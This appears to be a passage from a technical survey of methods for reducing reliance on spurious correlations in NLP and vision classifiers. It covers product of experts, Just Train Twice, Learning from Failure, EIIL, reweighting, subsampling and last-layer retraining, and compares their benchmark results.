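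*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) compared several methods on all three, using the same BERT model and the same bias-only models. One was the paper's own *confidence regularization*, which first trains a teacher model with ERM. The main model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities after each is raised to the power 1 − b_y and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If the teacher gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and b_y is 0.9, the target becomes (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The example still counts in training, but the main model learns to predict its label with less confidence.

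The table gives accuracies in percent. The columns for ordinary data show the same models as the hard-subset and FEVER-Symmetric columns beside them.

| Method | HANS | MultiNLI, hard subset | MultiNLI, ordinary | FEVER-Symmetric | FEVER, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.1 | 76.8 | 84.6 | 57.9 | 85.8 |
| Product of experts | 69.2 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 61.7 | 83.3 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.9 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 60.4 | 83.1 |
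| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 60.5 | 86.4 |

Every method beat ERM on the data meant to expose the shortcut. The ranking of the methods is less certain because HANS scores vary a lot between runs; product of experts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over five runs.

The methods ranked differently in other experiments. In tests by Clark and colleagues, reweighting reached 69.2% on HANS, product of experts 67.9% and ERM 62.4%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got 69.3% with debiased focal loss and 66.3% with product of experts. Tuning γ raised their focal loss result to 72.0%, but they chose γ on the test data, as Clark and colleagues had done with their own setting. On FEVER-Symmetric, product of experts gave a much larger gain, from 56.5% to 66.3%, without reducing performance on ordinary data.

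The improvement on HANS was also uneven, which the average doesn't show. He et al. scored the non-entailment pairs separately using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. With their best bias-only model, BERT's score rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on pairs with rearranged words. It rose less, from 0.4 to 41.2, on pairs where the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis "The lawyer danced".

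Debiased models can also do better on datasets with different artifacts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten such datasets. Product of experts improved accuracy on all ten, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, although the researchers tuned the strength of debiasing for each dataset on its own validation data.

### The cost on ordinary test data

Debiased models should lose some accuracy on ordinary test data, because the shortcut still works there. The method itself causes further loss. An example that the shortcut solves may also contain something worth learning, but its gradient is close to zero, so the main model effectively has less training data. Utama and colleagues traced most of the loss in a product-of-experts model on MultiNLI to these examples. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the ordinary accuracy, but also the poor results on HANS.

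The drop in accuracy tends to be larger for weaker models. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, debiased focal loss lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.5% to 89.6%. It lowered the accuracy of InferSent, an older network, from 84.2% to 73.5%, while raising its accuracy on the hard subset from 68.9% to 73.1%. Product of experts gave InferSent higher accuracy than debiased focal loss on both, with 80.4% on SNLI and 73.7% on the hard subset.

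It also depends on how much of the data the shortcut solves. Quora Question Pairs asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and word overlap alone is enough to answer almost 80% of its training examples. The overlap model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of them, while only 12% of MultiNLI examples had predictions that confident. On PAWS, a test set of question pairs with nearly the same words, ERM recognised 96.9% of the duplicates but only 9.8% of the non-duplicates. In the comparison by Utama and colleagues, product of experts recognised 71.0% of the duplicates and 49.9% of the non-duplicates. Confidence regularization recognised 91.0% and 19.8%, so it avoided most of the loss on duplicates by correcting less of the shortcut.

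### Several artifacts at once

Removing one shortcut can leave a model more dependent on another. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built bias-only models for word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length, and used them to debias BERT on MultiNLI. Product of experts with the overlap model raised accuracy on HANS from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered it from 73.9% to 70.1% on a test set built to counter giveaway words in the hypothesis. Using the length model instead lowered accuracy on HANS from 63.8% to 59.5%.

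They then tried to remove all three shortcuts together:

| Training | HANS | MultiNLI, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.8 | 83.5 |
| One product with all three bias-only models | 61.5 | 81.2 |
| One loss with the three weights multiplied | 54.6 | 84.0 |
| Three separately reweighted models, combined at test time | 72.5 | 84.5 |

Combining separately debiased models worked best, but it requires running three models for every prediction, and some of the gain may come from combining models rather than from debiasing them.

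Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with a single loss. They combined two bias-only models in one product, the first for the hypothesis and the second for word overlap and sentence structure. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.0% on HANS and from 77.6% to 78.6% on the hard subset of MultiNLI. Sentence length may explain the different outcomes, since correcting for it alone had hurt Liu and colleagues' results on HANS. A product can also overcorrect when two bias-only models pick up the same clue, because it counts that clue twice.

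### A 2026 test on SNLI

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Aby Mathew, April 2026) tested the method on SNLI. The main model was a small version of ELECTRA with 14 million parameters. Its accuracy was 89.10% after debiasing and 89.30% after ERM, a difference of about 20 test examples that could easily be chance. The main result was that it agreed with the bias-only model less often, choosing the same label on 45.00% of examples after debiasing, down from 49.85%.

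Even a perfect model would agree with the bias-only model whenever that model is right, which here was 45.8% of the time. A model with 89.1% accuracy would agree about 43.8% of the time if its errors were unrelated to the artifacts and split evenly between the two wrong labels. By this measure, ERM had about six points of excess agreement and the debiased model about one.

Mathew also reports an accuracy of 57.7% for a hypothesis-only model, but the agreement figures cannot be for a model that accurate. Two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right on at least 46.8% of the examples, which is more than the reported agreement.

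A bias-only model with 45.8% accuracy detects artifacts poorly. Its accuracy is closer to chance than to the 67% of Gururangan and colleagues' classifier or the 69% of the network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The debiased model could therefore still rely on many artifacts that the bias-only model missed.

The training method also differs from product of experts, despite the paper's title. It gives each example a weight proportional to 1/(c^1.5 + ε), where c is the bias-only model's highest class probability and ε is a small constant. The weight doesn't depend on which class is correct, so if the bias-only model predicts b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), a bias-conflicting example is downweighted as much as one the shortcut classifies correctly. If 90% of the hypotheses with a certain word are contradictions, they still make up 90% of the weight for that word. The method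 reduces the influence of these hypotheses on training but leaves the correlation between the word and the label unchanged among them.

Mathew did not report results on HANS or the hard subset of SNLI. On 150 test examples with negation and high word overlap, the debiased model scored 82.7% and ERM scored 78.9%, a difference of about six examples. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about product of experts, and the earlier results on HANS and the hard subsets are a better guide.

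### A bias-only model without a known artifact

The same losses can work when nobody has identified the artifact, if something else can replace the bias-only model. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a copy of the main model trained on very little data. They had first added a code for the label to some MultiNLI examples and tracked how BERT learned from them. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every test example with a correct code and wrong on almost every one with a misleading code. This suggested that a model learns simple shortcuts before it learns the task.

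For MultiNLI, they trained the copy on 2,000 examples for three passes. Product of experts with this copy reached 68.5% on HANS, compared with 67.9% with a bias-only model designed around word overlap. Accuracy on ordinary data was 80.7%, 2.2 points lower than with the designed model, because the copy had picked up several shortcuts and so more examples lost their influence on training. Gradually flattening the copy's probabilities during training recovered 1.2 of those points but lowered accuracy on HANS to 66.8%.

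Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) later improved the substitute in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*. They trained a separate small classifier for each label, which separated shortcut-solvable examples from bias-conflicting ones more sharply. Their debiased BERT reached 72.6% on HANS, compared with 62.4% for ERM, but scored lower on ordinary MultiNLI data, at 82.7% compared with 84.5%. When the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise but did not follow from it, the debiased model was still right only 26.4% of the time, up from 10.0%.

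## When neither is known: Just Train Twice and other ways to infer the groups

If nobody has labelled the groups or identified the artifact, a first model's mistakes can show where a shortcut fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a very simple method of this kind. Just Train Twice (JTT) has two stages:

1. Train an *identification model* with ERM for only T passes through the data, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
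2. Train a second model with ERM on a dataset that contains every example in the error set λ times and every other example once.

Just Train Twice keeps only the second model. Suppose a dataset has 950 majority examples, where the shortcut works, and 50 minority examples, where it fails, and λ is 20. If the first model misclassifies 20 majority and 40 minority examples, the majority's total weight becomes 930 + 20 × 20 = 1,330 and the minority's becomes 10 + 40 × 20 = 810. The minority's share of the training weight rises from 5% to 38%.

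An overfitted first model might misclassify only 1 majority and 2 minority examples. The totals are then 969 and 88, so the minority's share rises to only 8%. Minority examples make up two thirds of the error set in both cases, but the second set is too small to change the minority's share much.

### Why the first model's errors are useful

JTT relies on the first model learning the shortcut before the task, as BERT did in the experiment by Utama and colleagues. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed the same order on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. The loss on examples that fit the colour rule quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples, which break the rule, rose at first and began to fall only once the other loss was near zero. If training stops early, the network still gets many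 bias-conflicting examples wrong, and a strong L2 penalty has a similar effect.

A network learns the bias-aligned examples first only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the task. When colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% on test images with no link between colour and digit. A network trained on images without the link scored 96.4%. Nam and colleagues then trained a network to recognise the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature. It scored 99.97%, and the two kinds of example had almost the same loss throughout training. The errors of such a network would not reveal the bias-conflicting examples, but the spurious feature did no harm in this case.

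### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on the three earlier datasets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Toxicity in that dataset correlates with mentions of eight identities, such as female or Muslim, which gives 16 overlapping groups. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
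|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 points below ERM's. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, which makes JTT's result there less impressive.

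CVaR DRO also gives extra weight to examples with a high loss, but it chooses them again at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among its chosen examples varied between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% for JTT. JTT itself got worse when Liu and colleagues kept updating the error set. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes and 77.1% with one every 10. The cause is still unclear, but examples may leave the set as soon as the model has fitted them, after which the shortcut returns.

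### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check the error sets. The table covers the group on which ERM did worst in each dataset, in percent:

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Share of error set (precision) | Part of the group in the error set (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 19.1 | 87.5 |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9 | 9.4 | 94.7 |
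| MultiNLI | neutral, with negation | 1.0 | 2.2 | 67.1 |
| CivilComments | toxic, mentions Christians | 0.9 | 7.8 | 96.9 |

On Waterbirds, these figures imply an error set of about 257 images. Roughly 49 are waterbirds on land and 69 are landbirds on water. Another 136, more than half of the set, are waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works, so they are not bias-conflicting. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds are rare, making up 23% of the training data.

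These extra images helped. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to upweight only the bias-conflicting images. That reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, so part of JTT's success comes from correcting the imbalance between classes. The choice of individual images within each group mattered little. When they swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86.0%.

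Just Train Twice used λ = 100 on Waterbirds. At that value, a rule based only on the background would be right on about 61% of the reweighted data, down from 95% of the original data.

The error sets for the two language datasets were less informative. On MultiNLI, the set contained about 60,000 examples, nearly 30% of the training data. The worst group was only about twice as common in it as in the whole dataset. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. Selecting the errors therefore mostly selected for the rare label, which fits with label balancing working so well.

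### Choosing when to stop

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose T and λ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The best settings varied widely across datasets, from T = 60 passes and λ = 100 on Waterbirds to T = 2 passes and λ = 6 on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the final model did well with T between 40 and 60, and worse with T = 20 or T = 100.

Choosing the settings by *average* validation accuracy lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Both figures are below ERM's in the table above, though ERM had group labels in validation. But a small labelled set may be enough. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the group-labelled validation set (119 images), and 76.0% with a twentieth.

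*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoided choosing T by using a fully trained network. Such a network may have memorized the bias-conflicting images individually, in which case small changes to those images would easily change its predictions. Kumar therefore blurred every training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. In Waterbirds, this flagged 70.4% of the bias-conflicting images, and 36.6% of all flagged images were bias-conflicting.

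Kumar then trained a new network with equal total weight on the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one run on one dataset with one amount of blur.

### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time and deliberately exaggerates the first one's bias. The first network minimizes the *generalized cross-entropy* loss

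loss = (1 − p_y^q) / q

where p_y is the probability it gives to the labelled class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p_y^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p_y = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient, while one with p_y = 0.01 keeps only 10%. Training thus reinforces what the network already gets right, which early on is mostly the examples that the shortcut solves.

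The second network is the one that gets used. It trains with an ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

w = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

where ℓ_B is the example's ordinary loss under the biased network and ℓ_D is its loss under the second network. Suppose the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the second network gives it 0.70. The losses are 0.05 and 0.36, so the weight is 0.13. For a bias-conflicting example with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.50, the losses are 3.00 and 0.69 and the weight is 0.81.

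On Colored MNIST with 99% of the training images fitting the colour rule, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on test images where colour was not linked to the digit. Group DRO, which used colour labels, reached 71.3%. When LfF's biased network was trained with an ordinary loss, which removes the exaggeration, accuracy was only 49.9%. Nam and colleagues explain that this network had partly learned to recognise the digits, so its losses were a poorer guide. JTT limits the same problem by stopping the first model early. On the four datasets in Liu and colleagues' comparison, LfF scored 2.4 to 10.5 points lower than JTT.

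### Environment inference

Another method turns the first model's errors into groups that group DRO can use. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, call their method EIIL. It divides the training data into two *environments*, starting from a reference model trained with ERM. A reliable feature should predict the label equally well in both environments:

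E[y | Φ(x), e₁] = E[y | Φ(x), e₂]

Here Φ(x) is the reference model's representation of input x, and e₁ and e₂ are the environments. EIIL searches for the division that violates this condition most strongly.

To do so, it multiplies the reference model's outputs by a number w, set to 1, and measures how quickly the loss in an environment changes with w. A large gradient means that rescaling the outputs would lower the loss in that environment. EIIL keeps the model fixed and adjusts each example's probability of belonging to each environment to make the gradient as large as possible. Creager and colleagues prove, for a simple case with binary features, that if the reference model uses only the shortcut, the strongest violation comes from putting the examples that the shortcut classifies correctly in one environment and the rest in the other.

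EIIL can divide the data almost the same way as JTT, but JTT then applies a fixed λ, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights during training. Group DRO with EIIL's environments reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On CivilComments, the three figures were 67.0%, 61.6% and 69.8%.

Creager and colleagues also showed how EIIL can fail. They varied the share of wrong labels in a two-class version of Colored MNIST. When more than 20% were wrong, colour predicted the training label better than shape did, so the reference model learned colour and EIIL worked well. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the reference model learned shape. ERM then did well, but EIIL did badly because it treated the useful feature as the one to remove. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked at every noise level. An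 engineer therefore needs some reason to think that the reference model relies on a shortcut. Lokhande and colleagues warn more generally that errors in the first stage of JTT and EIIL carry over into the second.

### Retraining on independent splits

A group-labelled validation set can also serve as training data. Nguyen and colleagues train a network with ERM on the ordinary training set, then retrain only the last layer with group DRO on half of the validation set. They use the other half to choose the final model. This method does not infer groups, but it needs the same group labels that JTT uses for tuning.

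Its worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments, 1.0 to 7.4 points above JTT. With only 5% of the validation labels, it reached 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA, compared with 76.0% and 82.2% for JTT. On these benchmarks, training on part of a small group-labelled set works better than using all of it to tune JTT.

The last layer must learn from examples that the network has not trained on. It can learn little from examples the network already fits, and the features the network computes for them may differ from those it computes for new images in the same group. In a separate experiment with group labels on the training set, Nguyen and colleagues held back 30% of the Waterbirds training images for the last layer and got a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%. When they trained both stages on the same images, the accuracy was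 75.2%.

### Mislabelled examples

A high loss can also mean the label is wrong. This is a particular concern in reinforcement learning, where an exploit earns the reward meant for a correct answer.

Suppose 10% of the labels in each group are flipped in the earlier two-class dataset of 950 majority and 50 minority examples. A first model that follows the shortcut exactly would misclassify the 95 mislabelled majority examples and the 45 correctly labelled minority examples. The other five minority examples have flipped labels that agree with the shortcut, so they are not in the error set. Mislabelled examples make up about 68% of the error set and, with λ = 20, 52% of the total training weight.

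*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) measured the damage by flipping training labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent. END is the method the paper proposes.

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| | JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
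| | END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| | JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| | END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

On Waterbirds, mislabelling 10% of the images was enough to make JTT worse than ERM. At 30%, its *average* accuracy was 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The final model had largely learned to give the wrong class, as expected when repeated mislabelled images outnumber correctly labelled ones.

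END selects examples on which the first model is *uncertain*, whether or not its prediction matches the label. If a typical waterbird on water is mislabeled "landbird", a good first model will still confidently predict "waterbird", so END does not select it. This only works if the first model has not memorized the wrong labels. Oh and colleagues therefore train it with a loss that is robust to label noise, penalize overconfidence, and average the predictions of several snapshots of the network.

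Group labels alone do not protect against wrong class labels. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the training labels were wrong. The accuracy of the paper's own method fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. This method gives more weight to training images that resemble validation images of the same class from the bias-conflicting groups. A landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird looks unlike the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

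That method also worked when the wrong labels were all in the bias-conflicting groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups wrong, it reached 78.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while a method that corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples fell to 7.5%. But it needs a validation set with correct class and group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on such a set to withstand wrong training labels, and recommends spending more of a limited labelling budget on the set's quality.

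## What decides whether debiasing works

Group DRO, product of experts and Just Train Twice all change how much influence each training example has. The same method often helped a lot on one dataset and very little on another. One reason is that extra weight on an example can lose its effect as training goes on.

### When weights stop mattering

*Importance weighting* multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number, for instance to make a rare group count as much as a common one. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that it often makes no lasting difference to a network that can fit all its training data. In their simplest experiment, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to separate two classes of 512 points each, which lay on a plane with a gap between them. They gave the classes different weights and trained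 for 10,000 passes over the data. Early on, the weights moved the boundary between the classes. Over time, whatever the weights, it approached the *max-margin* boundary, which is the one farthest from the nearest points of both classes.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the gap runs from −1 to 1 on the horizontal axis, and the classifier's score for the right-hand class is sx + c, where x is the horizontal position. The boundary is where the score is zero, at x = −c/s. For a point with a large score m in favour of its correct class, the logistic loss is about e^(−m). If the right-hand class has weight w, the loss from the nearest point on each side is

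w · e^(−(s + c)) + e^(−(s − c))

For a given s, the best c is ½ log w, which puts the boundary at −log w / (2s). With w = 100, the boundary is 0.46 to the left of the middle when s = 5, but only 0.05 when s = 50. Because a line can separate the classes, a larger s always lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps increasing s, and the shift shrinks towards zero. Product of experts also adds a fixed shift to the logits, the bias-only model's log-probabilities, so its effect should fade in the same way if training goes on long enough.

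Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they trained a network to tell cats from dogs with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. After 1,000 passes through the training data, most of the weightings had no clear effect on how many test images the network classified as dogs. However, the effect of the weights can fade slowly. When they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weightings took over 100 passes to settle, and BERT is usually fine-tuned for only three or four. Reweighting can therefore still work in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

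An L2 penalty preserved some of the effect of the importance weights, probably because it keeps the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the scores and didn't preserve the effect. Byrd and Lipton found the role of the L2 penalty awkward, because the effect of the importance weights then depends on a setting with no obvious connection to them.

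*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained these observations formally. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. Its argument is simplest for a linear model with a squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the proportions in this sum, but the parameters can only move in directions that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable setting of the parameters fits every label. Every weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore reaches that setting, including the equal weights of ERM.

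Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks and add a condition on regularization. If training with an L2 penalty brings the squared loss below ε, the final predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by something on the order of √ε. The example weights can therefore matter only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needs strong regularization. The theorems assume unlimited training time and very wide, fully connected networks, so they do not rule out gains like the 17 points that group DRO achieved on Waterbirds with standard settings.

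A different loss can also keep the weights effective. Zhai and colleagues point to losses that shrink as a power of the score instead of exponentially, and these losses work for linear classifiers. If the loss in the example above were 1/m, the boundary with w = 100 would stay 0.82 to the left of the middle however large s became.

### Balanced subsampling

Discarding examples changes the data the network has to fit, so the effect can last. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and reweighting the loss did not correct the shift.

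Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested *balanced subsampling*, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this keeps 56 images from each group, or 224 of the 4,795. They compared it with other methods, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

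| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting by class | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Balanced subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

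Balanced subsampling matched group DRO to within the variation between runs on every dataset except MultiNLI, and each pass through the data took about an eighth of the time. It also depended less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, mean accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting by group. The theory of importance weighting predicts this pattern.

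With a wider hyperparameter search, ERM scored 12.9 points higher on Waterbirds and 32.5 points higher on CelebA than it had in the original tests of Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice then clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments. Much of its earlier lead on the image datasets may therefore have come from differences in how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method.

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat every other method by more than eight points. Balancing the six groups keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Few pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier needs other features for most of the data, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing leaves too little data to learn them. Group DRO can correct a mild correlation without discarding any data.

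Discarding data can also help when the data has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group then tends to contain more extreme examples, and these determine where a max-margin classifier places its boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that making the groups equal in size lowers the worst-group error in this case.

### Where the shortcut resides

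If a network has learned both the shortcut and the task, an engineer may only need to change how it combines them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network with ERM, discarding its last layer, and fitting a logistic regression on the remaining network's features, using a group-balanced part of the validation set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. On three of the four datasets, the new accuracy is above the best published result for group DRO or within 1.5 points of it.

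On these benchmarks, much of the problem is the weight the last layer gives to the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without any bias-conflicting Waterbirds images, and it still had a worst-group accuracy of 94% on birds against a grey background, almost the same as a network trained on balanced data.

Retraining more of the network can lower worst-group accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the whole network with group DRO on the 30% of training images they had held back. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.8%, compared with 90.2% when they retrained only the last layer. On CelebA the figures were 78.3% and 90.4%.

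Last-layer retraining fails if the network never learned useful features for the task. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to classify a picture in the bottom half of an image, with an easier cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, in the top half. When the digit always matched the picture's class in training, the network used only the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. Retraining the last layer could still recover the class of the bottom picture if that picture showed digits or clothing, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. Mismatching just 1% of the training images was enough for the network to learn useful features of the cars and trucks.

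The earlier layers can also favour one feature over another. Image networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people use shape. When shape and texture indicated different classes, an ordinary network followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

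The largest comparison, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found similar results across more than 10,000 models, trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On datasets where a spurious correlation was the main problem, balancing the data for the last layer alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM. Balancing the data for the rest of the network lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. On datasets where some feature was merely rare, balancing helped only when applied to the earlier layers, where it raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Neither kind of balancing helped when the test data contained features absent from training.

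### Choosing a model without group labels

On the datasets in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, group labels were more valuable for choosing a model than for training it. All the methods used group labels to choose settings, even those that trained without them. When the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method. Just Train Twice fell from 74.1% to 54.4%, below ERM's 57.9%. The best method that trained without group labels was only 4.3 points behind group DRO when both used the labels for validation.

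Class labels can sometimes replace group labels. Yang and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the *worst class* was highest. Averaged over six datasets, the chosen models came within 1.8 points of the best available worst-group accuracy. Models chosen by overall accuracy fell short of it by 15.0 points on average and by 30.9 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

Worst-class accuracy is probably a good guide when the worst group is in the class with the lowest accuracy. In CelebA, for example, blond men belong to the rarer class. In MultiNLI the three classes are equally common, so their accuracies may be less informative about negation. MultiNLI was not one of the six datasets. Even on CelebA, using worst-class accuracy as the guide lost 5.0 points.

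In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the gains from debiasing were much smaller than in the original papers when no group labels were available for training or validation. Mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 52.9% for Learning from Failure, and 64.5% for Group DRO with classes as its groups. Last-layer retraining did best, at 66.2%.

A model can also achieve high worst-group accuracy while making new errors. One that predicts "blond" more readily will recognise more blond men but also mislabel more people with dark hair. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision for the worst class, where precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct. They consider this especially worrying in medical diagnosis.

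### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Most of these benchmarks label only one shortcut, but real data often has several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study two at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two shortcuts are independent for each type of car, which gives these shares of the training data:

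| | Object matches | Object does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches | 90.25% | 4.75% |
| Background does not match | 4.75% | 0.25% |

Suppose an engineer knows only about the background shortcut and gives more weight to the 5% of images where the background doesn't match the label. The object shortcut still matches in 95% of those images, so it predicts the label as well as before, and it is now the easiest remaining clue because the background has become less useful. Labelling both shortcuts avoids this but makes the rarest group very small. With three independent shortcuts of this strength, only one image in 8,000 would conflict with all of them.

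Worst-group accuracy can fail to show that a method has reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing it on another, because it usually reflects only the images where both shortcuts are misleading. Li and colleagues therefore measured the drop in accuracy for images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both. They tested group DRO, balanced subsampling, last-layer retraining, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and EIIL, along with several kinds of data augmentation. Many of the methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on another. Bias-only models for MultiNLI had already shown this problem: correcting for word overlap made BERT worse on a test of giveaway words.

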